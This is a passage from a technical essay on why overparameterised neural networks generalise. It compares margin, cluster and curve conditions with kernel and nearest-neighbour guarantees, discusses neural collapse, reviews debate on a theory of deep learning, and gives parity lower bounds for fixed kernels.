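| 10 | 10²⁴ | 1 billion |

With five hidden layers, each pair of neighbouring layers would have about 2 × 10³⁸ weights between them.

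Much narrower networks work in practice. Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 units on noisy XOR data and found a test error of about 0.15d²/n, which matches the predicted dependence on d and n. For d = 6, the proved margin of 1/360 would require about 3 × 10²⁰ units. However, the experiment is small, since d = 6 gives only 64 possible inputs and a training set of a few hundred examples contains almost all of them.

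### The support vector machine as the benchmark

In all the results for deep networks, each additional layer weakens the guarantee because, for a fixed margin, it raises both the required width and the bound on the loss.

This line of work aims for the rate 1/(γ²n), which Hanneke and Kontorovich proved for the support vector machine. For inputs of length up to r, the rate becomes r²/(γ²n). With the scaling that Li and colleagues use, each hidden layer adds about 1 to the squared length of the tangent-kernel feature vector, so r² is about L and a support vector machine on these features has a bound of order L/(γ²n). For ten hidden layers, this is 100,000 times smaller than L⁶/(γ²n). The support vector machine also has no width requirement, because it can use the kernel formula directly. A sharper proof might remove the extra powers of L, but the network's bound would then only match that of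 a linear method on the same features.

The theory of regression has reached the same point. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved that deep ReLU networks trained with gradient descent or SGD attain the best possible rate for kernel methods, if the width is a large enough polynomial in the depth, the number of examples and the number of input coordinates. They split the network's error into four parts:

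- the difference between the network and its linear approximation
- the difference between that approximation and gradient descent with the kernel of the finite network
- the difference between the kernels of the finite and the infinitely wide network
- the error of gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel

The first three shrink as the network gets wider, and the fourth is the error of a kernel method. We can use this kind of argument to show that a network does as well as its kernel, but not that it does better.

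### Deep and shallow kernels

Depth could still help if a deeper network's kernel separated the same data with a wider margin. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) shows that this possible gain is limited for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere.

On a sphere, the tangent kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly, its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine waves on a circle. Each has a frequency k, and its eigenvalue determines how easily a kernel method learns a pattern of that frequency. Bietti and Bach prove that for large k the eigenvalues shrink like k^(−d), where d is the number of input coordinates, and that depth changes only the constant factor. The kernel of a network with one hidden layer cannot learn half of the high frequencies unless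 each unit has a threshold.

Two kernels with the same decay can represent the same functions, and a function's size under one is within a constant factor of its size under the other. The margins of any data set under the two kernels therefore also agree up to a constant factor, which can depend on the depth and on d but not on the data.

The decay is the same because it depends on how smooth the kernel is where the two inputs coincide. Scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs, the kernel of a network with L hidden layers is approximately

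1 − Lν/(2π)

for small angles ν. Plotted against the angle in both directions, this is a peak with a corner at the top. More layers make the sides steeper, but the corner remains a corner, and its presence sets the power of k. The theorem on two curves depends on the steeper sides, but that benefit is part of the constant factor, so it does not contradict Bietti and Bach.

They also compared the kernels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, using 50,000 training examples. The last row is the Laplace kernel e^(−‖x − x′‖), a simple formula that doesn't involve a network. Its eigenvalues decay at the same rate.

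| Kernel | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| Two hidden layers | 98.53% | 90.62% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.49% | 90.55% |
| Four hidden layers | 98.46% | 90.50% |
| Laplace kernel | 98.39% | 90.38% |

Bietti and Bach leave open whether depth benefits the kernels of other architectures, such as convolutional networks. They do find a benefit for step activations, which output 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of these kernels decay more slowly with each added layer, so deeper kernels can represent rougher functions. But a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of such a network.

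### Why the size of the margin matters

Separability in random features is a very weak requirement. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that two random ReLU layers, with random thresholds and sufficient width, make any two bounded classes that are at least some distance δ apart linearly separable with high probability, without training. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) shows that one such layer is enough. XOR clusters, intertwined curves and far more tangled classes become separable in this way. The features here are the outputs of the hidden units, not the derivatives that make up the tangent kernel, but the conclusion is similar.

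In the worst case, the width that Dirksen and colleagues require grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. It is much smaller for data with a simple structure, such as data that lie in a moderate number of balls with radii below about 1/√d. Their guaranteed margin shrinks as the required width grows. In the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues, the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of points, or with the number of small balls needed to cover the classes.

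By Ghosal and colleagues' formula, 767 random units make the four unscaled XOR points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) linearly separable with probability at least 99 per cent. The guaranteed margin is 0.000018, and each further point would divide it by about 17. The squared length of the 767 outputs is about 640, so with this margin the support vector machine's bound falls below 100 per cent only after about two trillion examples, even though the problem has only four possible inputs. The true margin is surely much wider, as the value of 0.21 for the tangent kernel suggests, but separability alone does not show this.

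The tangent features can also separate arbitrary labels. Ji and Telgarsky show that a separator exists for any labelling of a finite training set in which no two inputs are parallel, so the random-label version of CIFAR-10 is almost certainly separable in these features, just as the original is. But for arbitrary labels on 50,000 inputs that are all at least a distance of 1 from one another and from one another's opposites, their argument guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁸, even without the limit on how far single units may move.

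The two must therefore differ in the size of the margin. Ji and Telgarsky prove that random labels have a margin of at most order 1/√n in these features, just as they do for linear classifiers in input space. The quantity 1/(γ²n) then cannot approach zero as n grows, whereas it does if the margin stays fixed.

A large gap between the classes does not guarantee a useful margin either. For example, suppose each string of 200 bits is labelled by the parity of some unknown subset of its bits. Strings with different labels differ in at least one bit, so they are at least 1 apart, and a wide enough random layer makes them separable. But if the margin were reasonably wide for most subsets, gradient descent on the layer's fixed features would learn the parity efficiently, which the statistical-query bound of Kiani and colleagues rules out. The margin must therefore be extremely small for most subsets.

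## Which problems the conditions cover, and where real data stand

The conditions proved sufficient for generalisation only partly overlap. The table compares them, with one theorem for each. In every row, the number of examples also depends on the target error.

| Condition | What it requires | Admits | Excludes | Network and training | Number of examples depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability with a margin | A hyperplane in input space at least 1/‖w*‖ from every example | Two parallel arcs of length 1, 0.5 apart | XOR clusters | Brutzkus and colleagues: two-layer leaky ReLU network of any width, SGD | ‖w*‖², activation slope, learning rate |
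| Classes made of small, well-separated clusters | Classes at least δ apart, with l clusters each, no cluster wider than δ/(8l) | XOR clusters | The same parallel arcs | Li and Liang: very wide two-layer ReLU network, SGD | Number of classes and clusters, δ |
| Data on low-dimensional curves and surfaces | Two smooth closed curves that do not meet | Intertwined curves | XOR discs, which are two-dimensional | Wang, Buchanan and colleagues: deep, extremely wide ReLU network, gradient descent | Required depth, which grows with curvature and length and as the gap narrows |
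| Separability in the features of the network's tangent kernel | A margin γ in the features at the random starting weights | XOR with many irrelevant coordinates | For any useful γ, the parity of most subsets of 200 bits | Ji and Telgarsky: wide two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent | 1/γ |

The examples in the table show that linear separability, small clusters and disjoint curves do not imply one another. Long intertwined curves can be disjoint without being linearly separable or forming small clusters.

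All three have a gap between the classes, however, and a gap is enough for some positive margin in the tangent features, provided that the inputs include a constant coordinate. With that coordinate, the tangent features of a very wide network can approximate any continuous function, including one that is +1 on one class and −1 on the other. Conversely, a tangent margin of γ means the classes are at least about 2.4γ apart, because moving an input of length 1 by a small distance r changes a separator's value by at most about 0.82r.

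Unless we also know the size of γ, saying that data are separable in tangent features therefore means little more than saying that they have a gap. A margin in input space guarantees a γ of comparable size, but a gap alone does not, and the parities of 200-bit strings are a counterexample.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, start from the gap alone. A gap ensures that some two-layer ReLU network, of width W₀ and with weights between −1 and 1, classifies every possible input correctly with an output of size at least c. They prove that any network of width W > W₀ that minimises the training loss has a test error of at most the order of

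W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√(log d)/(c√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n),

where d is the number of input coordinates and δ is now the failure probability. The error bound shrinks as either the width or the training set grows, until the other term dominates. But the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum. A network of moderate width can compute a parity, so this bound needs only a moderate number of examples for it, while the statistical-query bound of Kiani and colleagues rules out learning most parities efficiently by slightly inaccurate gradients. The assumption about training hides the hard part of the problem.

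### Linear classifiers on real data

A linear classifier on raw pixels correctly classifies about 92 per cent of MNIST test images, but about 40 per cent of those in CIFAR-10. Hyperplanes in pixel space therefore do not separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes with wide margins, because if they did, 50,000 training examples would be enough for a low error.

Single pairs of digits are easier to separate. The 4,000 images of 3s and 5s that Brutzkus and colleagues used are linearly separable in 784 dimensions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane could separate fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ labellings of that many points, so the separability reflects structure in the digits. *Solvable Model for the Linear Separability of Structured Data* also reports unexpectedly high linear separability for MNIST, but describes it as a relatively simple and clean data set.

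*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measures what share of the examples one must remove from each of 13 data sets for a hyperplane to separate the rest. The share is at most 10 per cent in seven data sets and more than 21 per cent in three. So near-separability is common, but the margins can be narrow. After the removals, nine data sets have a margin of at least 0.001, and four have a smaller one. With inputs of length 1, a margin γ of 0.001 makes 1/γ² equal to a million, so the bounds are uninformative unless the training set has more than a million examples.

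### Classes that are apart but not compact

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gap between classes in four image data sets. Because they were studying adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a misclassification), they measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10, 0.094 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet. The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The smallest distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

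When such a gap exists, there is provably a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands small changes to the input. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, measuring distance to the full set of images the class could contain. A learner has only a sample of that set, so the proof does not show that anyone can learn the classifier from data.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also measured the width of each class, meaning the largest distance between two of its images. The table gives the results in Euclidean distance, along with the test accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule.

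| Data set | Smallest gap between two classes | Width of the classes | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.40 | 13.9 to 16.2 | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 46.2 to 51.7 | 35.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 15.3 | 104 to 145 | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0 | 33.1 to 52.5 | 17.6% |

CIFAR-100 has a gap of zero, which means it contains identical pictures with different labels. Li and Liang's condition requires a class that forms a single cluster to be at most an eighth as wide as the gap. Ignoring their requirement that inputs have length 1, the widest class is 54 times this limit in MNIST and 146 times in CIFAR-10. Splitting each class into several clusters would help only if its pictures fell into tight groups with clear space between them.

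The width is a harsh measure because two unusual images determine it. No two CIFAR-10 pictures can be more than 55.4 apart, the distance from solid black to solid white, so a class 51.7 wide must contain one very dark and one very bright picture. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is less sensitive to such extremes and differs clearly between the two data sets. An MNIST digit nearly always has a close neighbour of its own class, while a CIFAR-10 picture usually does not, even though the classes are apart.

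### How many dimensions images have

If data fill a d-dimensional surface evenly, the number of examples within a small distance r of a given one grows like r^d, so the distances from an example to its nearest neighbours give an estimate of d. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this method with between 3 and 20 neighbours. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers.

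They tested the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator, varying only ten of the generator's input numbers. The estimates of intrinsic dimension were close to ten. They then trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures. With more varying inputs, the networks needed more training pictures to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the number of varying inputs fixed, made almost no difference. This is good evidence that intrinsic dimension matters and the number of pixels does not, at least for pictures of this kind. Real data sets with higher intrinsic dimension were also generally harder to learn, with some exceptions when there were few training examples.

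The dimension estimates are much less certain. Kiani and colleagues used diffusion models to estimate the dimension d of MNIST and got 97, with a standard deviation of 18. When they shrank the digits to 12 by 12 pixels, the estimate fell to about 30. At the regression rate n^(−2β/(2β + d)) with smoothness β = 2, halving the error takes 6.7 times as many examples if d is 7, 19 times as many if d is 13, and 40 million times as many if d is 97.

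Nagarajan and Kolter's networks needed about five times as many examples to halve their error on MNIST. This fits the low estimates of the dimension better, but the comparison is loose because Nagarajan and Kolter measured classification error and the rate is for squared error. The dimension may also be high, with labels that are far easier to learn than the hardest function of the same smoothness.

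Even the lowest estimate is well above 1, the only dimension for which Wang, Buchanan and colleagues prove that gradient descent succeeds.

It is harder to tell whether text meets the conditions. Words are discrete symbols, and the simplest encoding gives each word its own coordinate, so any two different words are equally far apart. Distances become informative when a trained model turns the words into vectors, but they then reflect features that the model has already learned.

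### Neural collapse

Learned features often meet the conditions that raw inputs fail. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and the layers below supply its inputs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined these inputs in three kinds of convolutional network on seven image data sets with equally large classes. They continued training long after the networks had fitted practically every training label, and observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

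- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches 96.4 degrees.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

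The last two changes follow from the first two if the last layer converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues proved that it does when the features are fixed and separable. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes the end state as maximally separable features with a maximum-margin classifier on top.

Collapsed features satisfy the cluster condition and linear separability about as well as any data could. Each class is one cluster of width zero. With ten classes and class means scaled to length 1, any two classes are 1.49 apart, with a margin of 0.745. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes with 10,000 training images, 1/(γ²n) is then about 0.02 per cent, and the sum over all 45 pairs is below 1 per cent. Yet the networks of Papyan and colleagues mislabelled between 8.8 and 11.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images.

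The bound does not apply here because it requires features fixed independently of the training examples. Training fitted these features to separate those examples, and new images do not map to the same points. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. With larger training sets, the test features collapsed more and the training features collapsed less. They also point out that test images cannot in practice collapse fully onto the correct points, because a network trained on ten examples would then classify as well as the best possible classifier.

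Collapse on the training set does not require informative data. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) studies a model in which each training example's feature vector is a free variable, unconnected to any image. The same geometry emerges, although the model cannot classify new examples. Since the inputs play no part, random labels would give the same result.

Training past the point of zero training error tends to raise test accuracy slightly. Between that point and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and data set, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. The networks had already reached almost all of their final accuracy when training error reached zero.

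### Separability layer by layer

Classes start to become more distinct before the last layer. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2022) measured the scatter within classes relative to the scatter between them after every layer. In trained networks, each layer reduced this ratio by roughly the same proportion. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, each layer multiplied the ratio by about 0.818, so it halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2 per cent of its value for raw pixels. Before training, the ratio could rise from layer to layer. The steady reduction appeared only after about 100 passes through the data, so it results from training rather than from the architecture.

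Two other papers report changes in the same direction. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that class separation improves steadily on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, found that accuracy rises through the layers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The scatter ratio can fall without any improvement in linear separability. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that the ratio falls geometrically in networks without nonlinear activations, under conditions on the trained weights. Such layers can make each class more compact, but they cannot make two classes linearly separable if they weren't already so in the input.

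He and Su measured training data. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a more direct test for new images. Park and colleagues applied it to the features in the layer before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The rule was 92.8 per cent accurate on these features and 35.5 per cent accurate on raw pixels, while the network itself was 92.9 per cent accurate. The classes were still about seven times as wide as the smallest gap between them, so the features of new images do not meet the cluster condition either. But they are far better organised than the pixels, and the network's accuracy on new images depends on that improvement.

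A margin bound is valid for learned features if the lower layers are trained on one set of images and the last layer on another. The features are then fixed before the second set is used, so a wide margin on that set guarantees a low error. But the guarantee covers only the last layer. It assumes that the features learned from the first set also separate the images in the second, and this is the part of the network's success that a theory of feature learning would have to explain.

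## Why the guarantees do not explain the advantage of deep networks

The theorems on separable data, clusters, curves and tangent features prove that a network with far more weights than training examples can still predict well on new ones. None of them proves that the network predicts better than a perceptron or a kernel method would on the same data. A short argument shows why they cannot explain such an advantage:

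1. Wherever one of the conditions holds, some simpler learner has a guarantee at least as good as the network's.
2. An explanation of why networks outperform simpler learners has to include cases in which the simpler learner does worse.
3. The theorems therefore explain why large networks need not overfit, but not why deep networks outperform simpler methods.

A simpler learner here means one that uses features or a distance measure fixed before training. Its guarantee is at least as good as a deep network's if it reaches the same error with no more examples, up to constant factors.

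The second premise is a matter of logic. If a property of the data gives both methods a low error, that property cannot be the reason one has a lower error than the other. A network can satisfy an upper bound on its error whether it performs better than the other method, equally well or worse. The first premise is a factual claim, and it has to hold for each condition separately.

### Simpler learners under the same conditions

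On linearly separable data, the perceptron's bound is tighter than the leaky ReLU network's by a factor of at least 1/α². If the classes are separable in tangent features, a support vector machine on those features has a bound of order L/(γ²n), while the deep network's bound is of order L⁶/(γ²n).

For clusters, the simpler learner is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Li and Liang require different classes to be at least δ apart and each cluster to be at most δ/(8l) across. If a new input falls in a cluster that contains a training example, that example is at most δ/8 away, while every example of another class is at least δ away. The closest example therefore has the right label, so the rule can err only on inputs from clusters with no training examples.

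There are kl clusters. If a cluster has probability p, all N training examples miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and a new input falls in it with probability p. Averaged over training sets, the error is therefore at most

p₁(1 − p₁)^N + p₂(1 − p₂)^N + … + p_kl(1 − p_kl)^N.

A very rare cluster adds little to this sum because new inputs seldom fall in it. A common one adds little because the training set almost certainly contains it. The function p(1 − p)^N peaks in between, at p = 1/(N + 1), where its value is

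(1/N)(1 − 1/(N + 1))^(N+1) < 1/(eN),

with e = 2.718. Each of the kl terms is below this limit, so

expected error ≤ kl/(eN).

For 20 clusters and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.74 per cent. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove it for the total probability of all the outcomes that a sample misses, and show that it cannot be made much tighter. In the worst case, one cluster is common and the other 19 are equally rare. If each of those 19 supplies about one example in a thousand, the missed probability averages 0.70 per cent.

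The networks' guarantees hold with high probability and not just on average, but the nearest-neighbour rule can match that too. If the missed clusters have a total probability of ε or more, then some group of clusters with at least that probability contains no training example. There are at most 2^(kl) groups, and each such group escapes all N examples with probability at most e^(−εN). With probability at least 99 per cent, the error is therefore at most

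(kl · ln 2 + ln 100)/N,

or 1.85 per cent for 20 clusters and 1,000 examples. For the four XOR clusters and a target error of 10 per cent, 74 examples are enough. Li and Liang's proof needs about 3 × 10³⁵ for the network. The best of the later guarantees needs about 3,400, ignoring constants, and much tighter clusters.

The proof for the nearest-neighbour rule also needs a weaker assumption about the data, namely that each cluster is narrower than the gap between classes. Two parallel arcs of length 1 that are 0.5 apart violate Li and Liang's condition however finely one cuts them into clusters. Cutting each arc into three pieces satisfies the nearest-neighbour condition, and the expected error with 1,000 examples is then at most 0.22 per cent.

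The same argument applies to two curves that do not meet. Suppose each curve has length 5, the curves are at least 0.1 apart, and the examples are drawn uniformly at random along them. Cutting each curve into 51 equal pieces makes every piece shorter than the gap. About 940 examples are then enough to place at least one in each of the 102 pieces with probability 99 per cent, in which case the rule labels every point of both curves correctly. The theorem of Wang, Buchanan and colleagues also guarantees a correct label at every point, but it requires ten billion examples even for a network of depth 10.

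A nearest-neighbour rule can tolerate a small share of wrong labels if it takes a majority vote among enough neighbours. In the XOR data of Xu and colleagues, the squared distance between two examples from the same cluster is about 2d, with variation of order √d. For examples from different clusters it is larger by at least 2‖μ‖², which their theorem requires to be far more than √d. The nearest neighbours of a new input therefore all come from its own cluster, and most of them have the correct label.

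All these guarantees depend on the number of pieces being modest. *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024) uses the same argument without assuming clusters, by cutting the input space into small cubes. It assumes only that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input. The bound is twice the lowest possible error plus a term that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+1)) for N examples with d coordinates. Halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples when d is 10, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates. Networks are more likely to show an advantage on data like CIFAR-10 than on a few tidy clusters.

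### The gap on CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, quote CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 96 per cent for ResNet (a deep convolutional network), 85 per cent for kernels built from random features, and 77 per cent for the tangent kernel. The table lists these figures alongside Park and colleagues' results for the nearest-neighbour rule and Zhang and colleagues' results for kernels.

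| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | 35.5% |
| Kernel on raw pixels | 54% |
| Tangent kernel | 77% |
| Kernel on the output of a random convolutional layer | 83% |
| Random-feature kernel | 85% |
| ResNet | 96% |

The random-feature kernel makes almost four times as many mistakes as ResNet. Allen-Zhu and Li add that the gap grows on more complicated data sets, although both kinds of method can reach zero training error.

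The two kernel figures come from different papers, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Both figures also date from 2019, so they do not set a limit on what kernel methods can achieve. A better kernel would narrow the gap, but the remaining gap would still need an explanation.

Some of the difference does not come from learned features, since random, untrained convolutional filters close most of the gap between a kernel's accuracy on raw pixels and ResNet's. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, deep networks without convolution did slightly worse than the kernel on raw pixels. The puzzle is why a trained deep network is more accurate than a kernel using the best fixed features.

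### Objections to the argument

Brutzkus and colleagues would accept that their theorem does not explain the advantage of deep networks, since they present their setting only as a "good test bed" for the effects of having too many weights. The argument therefore criticises only the reading of the theorem as an explanation of why deep learning beats its rivals. The theorem also removes an obstacle to such an explanation, since a network that overfitted badly would have no advantage to explain.

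A more serious objection is that upper bounds on error do not show that two methods perform equally well. The network's true error may be far below its bound, and possibly below the simpler learner's error. This is correct, which is why the first premise compares guarantees and not actual errors.

But lower bounds on error limit what a network could gain from the conditions alone. Suppose each of 20 clusters is a single point, and a coin toss assigns it to one of two classes. No method can do better than guess on a cluster missing from the training set, so its expected error is at least half the total probability of the missing clusters. In Berend and Kontorovich's worst case with 1,000 examples, this minimum is 0.35 per cent, about half the upper bound guaranteed for the nearest-neighbour rule. For linear separability, Hanneke and Kontorovich similarly show that no method can improve on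 the support vector machine's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

A network could still do much better on particular data that meet a condition. For instance, the cluster labels might follow a pattern that lets the network infer the label of a cluster it has never seen. That pattern, which is not part of the cluster condition, would then explain the advantage.

Even if depth widened the margin, the trained network would be no better than its own kernel. Separating the classes more widely in the tangent features would improve the bound of order 1/(γ²n), but a support vector machine with the same deep kernel would benefit equally. This would only give deep kernels an advantage over shallow ones. Bietti and Bach's result limits that gain to a constant factor for fully connected ReLU networks, but not for convolutional ones.

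The last objection is that the conditions may hold further up in the network. Raw CIFAR-10 pictures do not form tight clusters, but the features in a trained network's upper layers come much closer to doing so, with neural collapse as the extreme case. The simpler learner also benefits from such features. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule did almost as well on learned features as the network itself. The network's advantage lies in how its lower layers learned those features, which theorems that assume the condition for their inputs do not address.

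### Harmless overfitting outside deep learning

Wilson reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, starting with the phenomena instead of the theorems. One of the examples is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

penalty = γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + … + γ¹⁵⁰w₁₅₀², with γ greater than 1.

When the data follow a simple curve, the polynomial uses mostly its low powers and predicts well. It can also fit pure noise exactly by using its high powers. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple solutions that does not rule out complicated ones.

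Double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters, also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson reproduces it with a linear model and traces it to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

In Wilson's view, networks differ from other methods mainly in representation learning. Most methods compute a weighted sum w·φ(x) of fixed features φ(x), whereas a network computes w·φ(x, v) and also learns the weights v that shape the features. For instance, predicting the angle at which a face is turned requires a measure of similarity that treats two different faces at the same angle as close, even if their pixels differ greatly. Distance between pixels is good enough if the training set has many faces at 59 and 61 degrees and the new one is at 60. With learned features, according to Wilson, a network can predict the angle correctly from training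 faces at much more distant angles.

Wilson also objects that most claims about what networks can do and kernels cannot tacitly assume a fixed kernel. One can also learn a kernel from data, as deep kernel learning does by applying a kernel to features from a network. This does not weaken the argument above, which defines the simpler learner by its fixed features, but it does mean that the important contrast is between fixed and learned features rather than between kernels and networks. Wilson admits that it is not entirely clear why networks learn features so efficiently in high dimensions.

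Wilson also doubts that the biases of stochastic training methods are necessary for generalisation, but the evidence for this is less favourable. One study supported the view with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a set of them fits the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. In later experiments, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found confounding factors in that study and worse results for guess and check, especially in wide networks.

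Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, settle the question for one model, matrix factorisation. The task is to reconstruct a matrix of low rank from a few measurements, and the learner represents it as a product of several matrices, one per layer. They prove two results about guess and check:

- As the layers get wider, it generalises worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. This holds for linear, tanh and sine activations, among others, but the proof does not cover the ReLU.
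- As the number of layers grows, it generalises better, until its reconstruction is perfect. This holds for linear activations and suitably normalised Gaussian weights.

In the experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout. So gradient descent is sometimes essential, and whether it is can depend on the shape of the network. The second result proves that depth helps a procedure that nobody proposes for practical training. It doesn't explain why a deep network trained by gradient descent would beat a simpler learner.

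### What a theory should explain

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory resembling mechanics in physics is emerging, which it calls learning mechanics. The theory would follow the training process and predict averages, such as the test loss of a typical run, instead of proving guarantees for the worst case.

Simon and colleagues likewise write that networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. Theorists can solve models based on the tangent kernel exactly and have learned a good deal from them, but these models leave out feature learning and often overestimate how many examples a network needs. Simon and colleagues agree with Wilson that a bias towards simple functions is an important principle, but think theorists still need to specify how training produces it. They expect the answer to depend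 on particular properties of networks and of natural data.

They acknowledge that there is no general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights, and they hope such a model would clarify the role of depth, among other things. Test loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computation used, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents for realistic networks.

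Their best practical example concerns the learning rate. The maximal update parameterisation prescribes how starting weights and learning rates change with network width, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC finds the case for some theory stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. LawrenceC argues that most of the work so far has explained known observations, and that its one clear application is tuning learning rates and similar settings. In their paper, Simon and colleagues answer a version of this objection by pointing out that a partial theory can be useful long before a complete one exists.

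Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC partly withdrew the criticism because of research on infinitely wide networks that do learn features. If the output of a network with N hidden units is scaled by 1/N, instead of the 1/√N of the tangent-kernel limit, the weights still move noticeably during training however large N is, so the features change. LawrenceC credited this research with cumulative progress and with predictions that experiments had confirmed.

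The retraction did not cover generalisation. LawrenceC still considered a theory of why overparameterised networks generalise, why some architectures work and which features they learn to be "far from established". In the same post, LawrenceC called the random-label experiments and the results of Nagarajan and Kolter damning for older approaches based on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes bounds.

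Wilson, by contrast, thinks PAC-Bayes bounds answer the random-label experiments. LawrenceC's verdict is too sweeping, because bounds based on a short description of the trained network do distinguish real labels from random ones. But LawrenceC is right that the larger question remains open, because these bounds do not explain how training produces a network with a short description.

One commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theory explains so little about the largest models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must refer to what the network is learning, and added that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues likewise hold that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data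 and a theory of how a network learns it.

Linear separability, small clusters and smooth curves do not explain the advantage of deep networks, because a learner with fixed features, such as a kernel method, can exploit them just as well. An explanation needs structure that training can discover but fixed features cannot capture. Allen-Zhu and Li observed in 2019 that most proofs had shown only that networks are as good as kernels, and their paper was an early attempt to prove that a network can do better.

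## Conditions under which depth provably helps

Researchers have tried to prove two claims about the advantage of deep networks. The first is that trained networks can outperform every kernel method, because they learn their features. The second is that deep networks can outperform shallow ones. A network with one hidden layer also learns features, so a proof of the first claim is no evidence for the second.

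### What no fixed kernel can learn

A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions k(xᵢ, x), one for each training example. The labels determine only the weights, so every possible predictor lies in the same n-dimensional space of functions.

Now take N possible targets that are orthonormal. This means that each has an average square of 1 over the input distribution, and that the product of any two averages zero. A simple count limits how many of them the method can learn:

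1. Choose orthonormal functions e₁, …, e_n that span the space of predictors.
2. For the target h, the best predictor has squared error 1 − (c₁² + … + c_n²), where cᵢ is the average of eᵢ·h.
3. For each eᵢ, the values of cᵢ² for all N targets add up to at most 1 (Bessel's inequality). The total over all n functions is therefore at most n.
4. Averaged over the N targets, the squared error is at least 1 − n/N.

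Parities, the products of sets of ±1 bits, are an example, because different parities are orthonormal when the bits are random. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 parities of three bits. Given 10,000 examples, any kernel method has a squared error of at least 0.938 averaged over these parities, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Reducing the average error to 0.5 requires at least 80,850 examples.

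The examples contain far more information than that. A random example rules out each wrong set of three bits with probability one half. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is about 0.015 per cent, so a search through all 161,700 sets would find the right one.

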